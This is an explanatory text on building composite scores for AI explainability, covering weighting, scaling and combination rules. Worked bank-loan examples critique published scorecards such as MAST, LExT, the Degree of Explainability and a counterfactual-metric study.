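Anyone who builds a composite has to choose the components, put them on one scale, give each a weight and combine them. Suppose two suppliers offer the bank systems X and Y, and the bank scores both from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, clarity and trail completeness. It multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

| | Faithfulness | Clarity | Trail completeness | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
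|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System X** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| **System Y** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Y wins with equal weights, and X wins if faithfulness counts for 60%. If the remaining weight is split equally between the other two, X wins whenever faithfulness counts for more than about 43%. The bank cannot use the measurements to decide which side of 43% to choose. Choosing equal weights is also a judgement that a gain of 0.1 in clarity is worth as much as a gain of 0.1 in faithfulness.

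The choice of scale can matter as much as the weights. Suppose officers rated clarity from 1 to 5, and X averaged 2.6 and Y averaged 4.2. Converting the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1 gives the 0.4 and 0.8 in the table. Many researchers instead use min-max scaling, which gives 0 to the worst system in the comparison and 1 to the best. X then gets 1, 0 and 0 on the three measures, Y gets 0, 1 and 1, and Y wins by 0.67 to 0.33 with equal weights.

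Now a third supplier offers a system that scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. It ranks far below the other two, but it widens the range of clarity and completeness scores, which shrinks Y's scaled lead on both. After min-max scaling, X beats Y by 0.70 to 0.67, although neither system has changed. Fixed endpoints prevent this, so a bank comparing suppliers over several years should use them.

Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, used a min-max composite on real data. They trained language models to classify texts, sometimes after a program had rewritten the texts to protect privacy. Their composite combines classification accuracy (measured by F1) with faithfulness. For film reviews, these were the average scores with the original texts and with one of the rewriting methods at its most private setting:

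| Weight on accuracy | Original texts | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.516 | 0.488 |
| 0.50 | 0.593 | 0.590 |
| 0.75 | 0.669 | 0.693 |

The winner changes at a weight just above one half. Scores varied widely among the five models in each average, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so none of these gaps is a good basis for choosing a winner. The faithfulness part averages four measures, two kinds of comprehensiveness and two of sufficiency, which can rank explanations differently.

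Components can also count for more or less than their weights suggest. If every supplier scores between 0.94 and 0.96 on audit trail completeness, that component hardly affects the ranking, even with a third of the weight. A bank that includes satisfaction, understanding and trust as separate components may be counting one opinion three times, because people's answers to those questionnaires overlap heavily.

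### When one component fails

Suppose system W keeps nearly complete records, and its explanations are clear but mostly false. It scores 0.1 for faithfulness and 0.95 for each of the other two measures. With equal weights, its composite is 0.67, the same as Y's.

A geometric mean reduces this problem. It multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a very low score pulls the result down much further than in an ordinary average.

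| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System X** | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| **System Y** | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| **System W** | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

W has the lowest geometric mean, but readers still can't tell from 0.45 what is wrong with it. The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. A system with ratings of 1, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale has a geometric mean of 2.9, which looks mediocre. If the bank first converts the ratings to 0, 1 and 1, the geometric mean is 0.

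A minimum threshold is blunter and easier to explain. If the bank requires at least 0.4 for faithfulness, W fails, however clear its letters are. If it requires 0.6, Y fails too. But a system scoring 0.59 then fails and one scoring 0.61 passes, even when the measurement error is larger than the difference between their scores.

The right rule for combining scores depends on whether one quality can make up for another. A bank might reasonably accept a slightly less clear letter in return for a much better audit trail, but it shouldn't accept a false letter just because it is easy to read. Faithfulness therefore needs its own minimum score.

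### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

Researchers have tested one scorecard, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), with security staff doing a version of their real work. A US public-private team created MAST in 2019 with support from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Its nine criteria come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for reports by human intelligence analysts. These standards include naming sources, stating uncertainty and considering alternatives, and MAST applies them to AI systems.

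Raters score each of the nine MAST criteria from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), so totals range from 9 to 36. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) set out to validate MAST in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*. They built two systems, each with one version designed to score high on MAST and another designed to score low. Facewise compares the photo on a traveller's ID with one supposedly taken at the airport. READIT groups and summarises documents for intelligence analysts.

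The researchers analysed results from 146 airport security officers, 73 for each version of Facewise, and from 23 intelligence analysts, 11 with the high version of READIT and 12 with the low one. The table shows the average ratings for the high and low versions:

| Criterion | How well can the system… | Officers (high / low) | Analysts (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | identify the sources and methods behind its results? | 2.85 / 2.48 | 3.27 / 2.50 |
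| Uncertainty | indicate and explain how uncertain its results are? | 2.85 / 2.32 | 2.91 / 2.42 |
| Distinguishing | separate its results from the underlying data? | 3.19 / 2.15 | 3.27 / 2.25 |
| Analysis of alternatives | identify and assess other plausible results? | 2.79 / 2.33 | 2.91 / 1.25 |
| Customer relevance | give users information and insight? | 3.00 / 2.34 | 3.18 / 3.17 |
| Logic | help the user understand how it got its results? | 2.97 / 2.07 | 3.18 / 2.25 |
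| Change | show how results compare with earlier analyses? | 2.88 / 2.51 | 2.82 / 1.75 |
| Accuracy | make the most accurate judgements possible? | 2.82 / 2.42 | 3.18 / 1.92 |
| Visualization | use visuals that clarify the message? | 3.14 / 2.42 | 3.09 / 2.42 |
| **Total** | | **26.5 / 21.0** | **27.8 / 19.9** |

The high versions got clearly higher totals in both groups. Among the officers, the difference was statistically significant for all nine criteria. Among the analysts, it was significant for all except uncertainty, customer relevance and visualization.

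These differences are weaker evidence than they look because participants saw a description of the relevant feature in their version next to each question. For sourcing, officers rating the low version of Facewise read that the screen did not name the sources of its training images. An officer who has just read that a feature is missing will naturally give a lower rating. The study therefore shows that MAST can detect features that the systems' designers built to satisfy MAST. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge the circularity but argue that the raters were independent, since none of them had helped to design the systems or the scorecard. This guards against favouritism, but the raters still read descriptions organised around the scorecard.

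The features also matched the criteria only loosely. "Distinguishing", which is about separating results from data, produced the largest difference among the officers. The corresponding feature was an alert for expired or digitally altered IDs, which is useful at an airport but has little to do with that distinction.

Officers rated the accuracy of the high version of Facewise at 2.82 and the low version at 2.42, even though both used the same face-matching algorithm. The high version displayed a certainty percentage and information about its performance in training. Officers apparently either took these displays as signs of accuracy or just rated the description they were given.

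Participants also filled in two established questionnaires about trust. People who gave higher MAST totals reported more trust, with correlations of about 0.6 among the officers and just under 0.8 among the analysts. But MAST totals correlated about as strongly with the officers' ratings of the system's benefit and credibility. Salehi and colleagues conclude that a MAST total resembles an average of these impressions, with perceived risk lowering the total. Since the same people answered all the questionnaires in one sitting, part of the correlation may reflect whether they liked the system.

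The difference between the two versions was less impressive for trust. On one trust questionnaire, the high version of Facewise scored 4.62 out of 7 and the low version 4.18, a significant difference. On the other, the scores were 4.26 and 4.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysts' overall trust didn't differ significantly on either questionnaire, though with 23 people only a large difference would have been detectable.

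Participants did not perform significantly better with the versions that had better MAST scores. Officers using the high version of Facewise judged 77% of the pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the low version, and took about two seconds longer per decision. The analysts had to find a hidden terrorist threat in news articles about a fictional city and write a short report. Their reports averaged 2.82 out of 5 with the high version and 3.33 with the low version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

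Trust is a user's belief, while trustworthiness depends on how the system performs and whether users can detect its mistakes. High trust is therefore desirable only if the system is trustworthy. The researchers drew many of the test pairs from a difficult set of images on which the face-matching algorithm was right about 56% of the time, and they told the officers nothing about its performance in advance. An officer who trusted it more on those pairs could have been making a mistake. Salehi and colleagues didn't check whether trust matched performance, and they call the link between MAST and trustworthiness an open question.

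A stronger test would keep the screen the same and change the algorithm. If officers gave the same MAST total to a system that was right 95% of the time and to one that was right 56% of the time, MAST would be measuring the screen. The bank could likewise add a confidence figure, a details page and a chart to the loan officer's screen without changing the model. The MAST total would probably rise, but the postcode would influence refusals as much as before.

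The total can also hide a failure. A system that scored 1 for logic, 1 for accuracy and 4 for everything else would get 30 out of 36, more than either high version averaged. MAST is more useful as a list of questions for designers. "Change", for example, could prompt the bank to show an officer that last year's version of the model recommended approval for the same applicant.

### Three other proposals

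Shailya and colleagues combine plausibility and faithfulness in their LExT score, which applies to explanations that language models write. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2023) proposes the Degree of Explainability, which measures how well a body of text can answer questions about a topic. *AI Explainability Scorecard* (Novack, 2025) offers a form with ratings from 1 to 5. It is an industry proposal, not a research study, and was published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Novack works for Aiceberg, a company that helps businesses build explainability into their AI systems.

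| Proposal | Components | Combination rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Nine ratings from 1 to 4 | Sum, from 9 to 36 | Two test systems, 169 security staff |
| LExT | Plausibility and faithfulness, each made from smaller scores | Harmonic mean, from 0 to 1 | Scores for six small models on two medical datasets |
| Degree of Explainability | Relevance of a text to many types of question | Average of sums, with no upper limit | Two systems, 192 participants |
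| Novack's scorecard | Five ratings from 1 to 5 | Average | Novack's own ratings of types of model |

LExT has the most careful combination rule of the four. Shailya and colleagues start from the average of plausibility (P) and faithfulness (F) and subtract a penalty that grows with the gap between them. The formula simplifies to the harmonic mean:

LExT = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)²/(2(P + F)) = 2PF/(P + F)

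A low component lowers the LExT score more than it would lower an ordinary average, as with the geometric mean. On questions about pain treatment, the medical model Biomistral scored 0.77 for plausibility and 0.24 for faithfulness. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.50, but the model's LExT score is 0.36.

Half of the plausibility score is "consistency", which is 1 minus the variance in how closely a model's repeated explanations match an expert's. Consistency is always high because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is always small. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave a coherent explanation on its first run and gibberish on its fifth. Its similarity to the expert's explanation fell from 0.87 to 0.32, but if the three runs in between scored in that range, its consistency would still be above 0.9. All six models scored at least 0.96 for consistency. Meditron, another medical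 model, therefore got 0.66 for plausibility on the pain questions even though its correctness was 0.33.

A more basic problem is that a model can earn credit on two of the three faithfulness tests without giving a faithful explanation. In one test, a larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the model under test gets credit for changing its answer to match. A model that goes along with any explanation it is given would score very well. Another test removes keywords and gives credit when the model answers "unknown". Meditron scored 0.59 on this test, which Shailya and colleagues attribute to its tendency to answer "unknown" by default.

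The published figures don't quite fit the method either. Averaging the three tests, as the method specifies, gives Meditron a higher faithfulness score than Biomistral on the pain questions (0.26 against 0.20), but the paper reports a lower one (0.19 against 0.24). Shailya and colleagues used LExT to rank models but didn't compare it with human judgements, or with models whose real reasons were known. A harmonic mean can keep plausible but unfaithful explanations from scoring well only if the faithfulness score measures faithfulness.

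The Degree of Explainability is based on a philosophical theory in which explaining means answering questions. Someone first lists the topics that need explaining, such as "credit score" or "refusal". Software then splits the text into small statements and uses a language model to estimate how relevant each one is to questions such as "why", "how" and "when" about each topic. It discards near-duplicates and statements below a relevance threshold. For each question, it adds up the relevance of the remaining statements, then averages the sums over all topics and question types.

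Sovrano and Vitali score a sentence about how aspirin treats pain and inflammation as an example. Two of its statements about aspirin have a relevance of 0.8 and 0.6 to the question "why", for a total of 1.4. The total for "how" is also 1.4, so the topic "aspirin" averages 1.4. "Prostaglandins", the substances that aspirin blocks, gets 0.7, while "pain" and "inflammation" get 0 because nothing about them passes the threshold. The overall score is the average of the four topic scores, 0.525.

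The method gives all topics and types of question equal weight. Sovrano and Vitali concede that "why" may matter more than the others, but they prefer a simple rule to a disputed set of weights. Because the method adds up statements, a longer text can always score higher. In one test, a credit approval system's original explanation of its refusals scored 0.50. The score rose to 7.45 after the researchers added 58 web pages, mostly general advice about credit.

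Sovrano and Vitali used quiz results from two earlier studies, one on the credit system and one on a heart disease predictor, to test whether a higher score meant a better explanation. People with the extra pages did better on questions that the original explanation didn't cover, as expected, because those pages contained the answers. Many of the questions were also about general knowledge, such as what LDL is, rather than why the model reached its result.

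Across the explanations, the correlation between the Degree of Explainability and quiz scores was about 0.62, with a p-value of 0.38, which together imply only four data points. Sovrano and Vitali nevertheless write that their experiments "clearly and undoubtedly" support the measure. The measure doesn't assess whether an explanation is true, and they recommend using it with a test of correctness. Without such a test, the bank could raise its score by attaching a hundred pages of financial advice to a letter that leaves out the postcode.

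Novack's scorecard asks for ratings of faithfulness, comprehensibility, consistency, accessibility (how easily someone can obtain and use the explanation) and optimization clarity (how much it helps engineers improve the system). These criteria are sensible, but averaging the ratings oddly puts large language models above transformers, the type of neural network on which most of them are built. Large language models average 3 out of 5 and transformers 2.6, although Novack rates transformers higher for both faithfulness and consistency. Large language models get 2 for faithfulness, 1 for consistency and 2 for optimization clarity, but their fluent, readily available explanations earn 5 for both comprehensibility and accessibility.

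Language models score 3.8 when paired with a simpler program that finds similar past cases and offers them as an explanation. That score includes a 5 for consistency because the added program always returns the same cases for the same input, but the language model itself may be as erratic as before. Novack rated whole families of models without a second rater and didn't test whether the ratings predict anything. A bank could use the five headings to organise a discussion with a supplier, but it would learn little from a score of 3.8.

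### Combining measures to predict human ratings

Researchers could fit the weights to data instead of choosing them arbitrarily. They could collect people's ratings of some explanations, calculate several automated measures for the same explanations, and find the weighted combination of measures that best predicts the ratings.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues tried this with counterfactual explanations in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (March 2026). For the loan applicant, such an explanation might be that the system would have recommended approval if she had owed €3,000 less. They generated almost 1,000 explanations for models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese someone was, or whether someone had heart disease, and selected a varied sample of 85. Then 167 people rated these for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail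 and satisfaction, with about 24 sets of ratings per explanation.

The researchers calculated seven standard measures, including how many facts the explanation changes, how large the changes are, and whether the altered case resembles real ones. Over all 85 explanations, only one measure, the "trust score", had a significant correlation with the average rating. It compares the altered case's distance from different categories in the data and does not measure people's trust. Its correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were all between -0.1 and 0.1.

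Results also differed by subject. For mushrooms, measures of how much an explanation changed had moderate to strong negative correlations with several ratings. For obesity, some correlations were positive, and for heart disease, none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people prefer small changes in explanations about mushrooms and fuller explanations about obesity. That inference depends on how they coded the answers. On their questionnaire, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and they don't report reversing the numbers. If they didn't reverse them, the correlations would imply the opposite preferences. The correlations would be equally strong, so the main finding would not change.

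Combining measures didn't help. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven measures with five kinds of prediction model. They tested each model on explanations it hadn't seen and calculated R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating. The best kind of model, the random forest, averaged −0.47, which is worse than guessing the average. In one example the paper describes in detail, predicting satisfaction with explanations about heart disease, the best combination reached 0.33. It used three measures, and using more than three or four made predictions worse.

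The study is too small to rule out a useful combination. Each subject had only 25 or 30 explanations, enough to detect strong relationships but not moderate ones. Raters agreed poorly with each other, though averaging many ratings reduced the noise. Even so, a bank fitting its own weights would often have no more data than this, and its weights would mostly reflect chance.

Failing to predict human ratings means different things for different measures. Designers favour explanations with few changes because they expect people to find them easier to follow, so ratings are a fair test of that measure. Ratings would be a poor test of faithfulness, because people can't judge it from the explanation alone. If the bank fitted its weights to applicants' ratings, its score would measure plausibility, and any weight on faithfulness would depend on how much applicants happened to like faithful explanations.

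In the same study, Liedeker and colleagues averaged people's answers to the five rating questions into a single quality score. This was sensible because the answers rose and fell together so closely that one underlying factor accounted for 74% of their variation, and averaging them cancels some of the error in each. Averaging different qualities, such as faithfulness, clarity and trail completeness, only imposes a decision about how much each one matters.

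### One score or several

A bank sometimes needs a single ranking, for example when twenty suppliers bid for a contract. A manager who reads twenty sets of separate scores and then picks a favourite is also weighting those scores, but nobody can see the weights. Publishing a composite's formula before the bids arrive makes it harder to choose a favourite first and find reasons afterwards. A composite also makes it easier to compare branches or follow a system from year to year, as long as the components, endpoints and weights stay the same.

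The argument is weaker for monitoring. Suppose an update lowers system X's faithfulness from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises its clarity from 0.4 to 0.7. With equal weights, its composite stays at 0.60, so a manager watching only that score would not notice that the letters have become easier to read but less faithful. Separate alarms for each component would catch this and show engineers where to look.

Suppliers will also tailor their systems to the formula. Rewriting a system's text is usually cheaper than making its explanations more faithful, but with equal weights the same gain in either score raises the composite equally. X could overtake Y if its supplier raised its clarity score from 0.4 to 0.65, without making any explanation more faithful.

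The alternative is a profile, which lists the scores separately. It suits legal duties particularly well, because meeting one duty doesn't excuse failing to meet another. De Santis and Esposito, in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, match requirements of the EU's AI Act to separate indicators. For logging, they suggest the completeness of the audit trail and the share of events logged. For human oversight, they suggest whether a person can override the system and how long an intervention takes. For transparency, one of their indicators is the share of outputs that come with an explanation from a standard attribution method.

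A profile needs valid components as much as a composite does. A bank could score 100% on that last indicator by attaching an attribution to every refusal, even if all the attributions were wrong. Keeping the scores separate at least lets an auditor see which measure the bank used and challenge it.

A profile can also show how certain each score is. Suppose the component scores for X and Y have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.1. With equal weights, the difference between the two composites has a standard error of about 0.08. Y's lead is only 0.07, so the bank has no good evidence that Y is better, even if everyone accepts the weights.

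A profile also lets applicants, officers and auditors apply their own weights, which they cannot do with a published composite because they cannot recover the separate scores from it.

When choosing a system to buy, the bank can use both a scorecard and a composite score. It could reject any system that falls below a minimum on any component, then use the composite only to rank the rest. A minimum of 0.4 would eliminate system W and leave X and Y. The report to the bank's board could then give all six scores for X and Y and state that Y ranks first unless faithfulness counts for more than 43% of the composite. The board would then know that X is more faithful, while Y is clearer and has better records.
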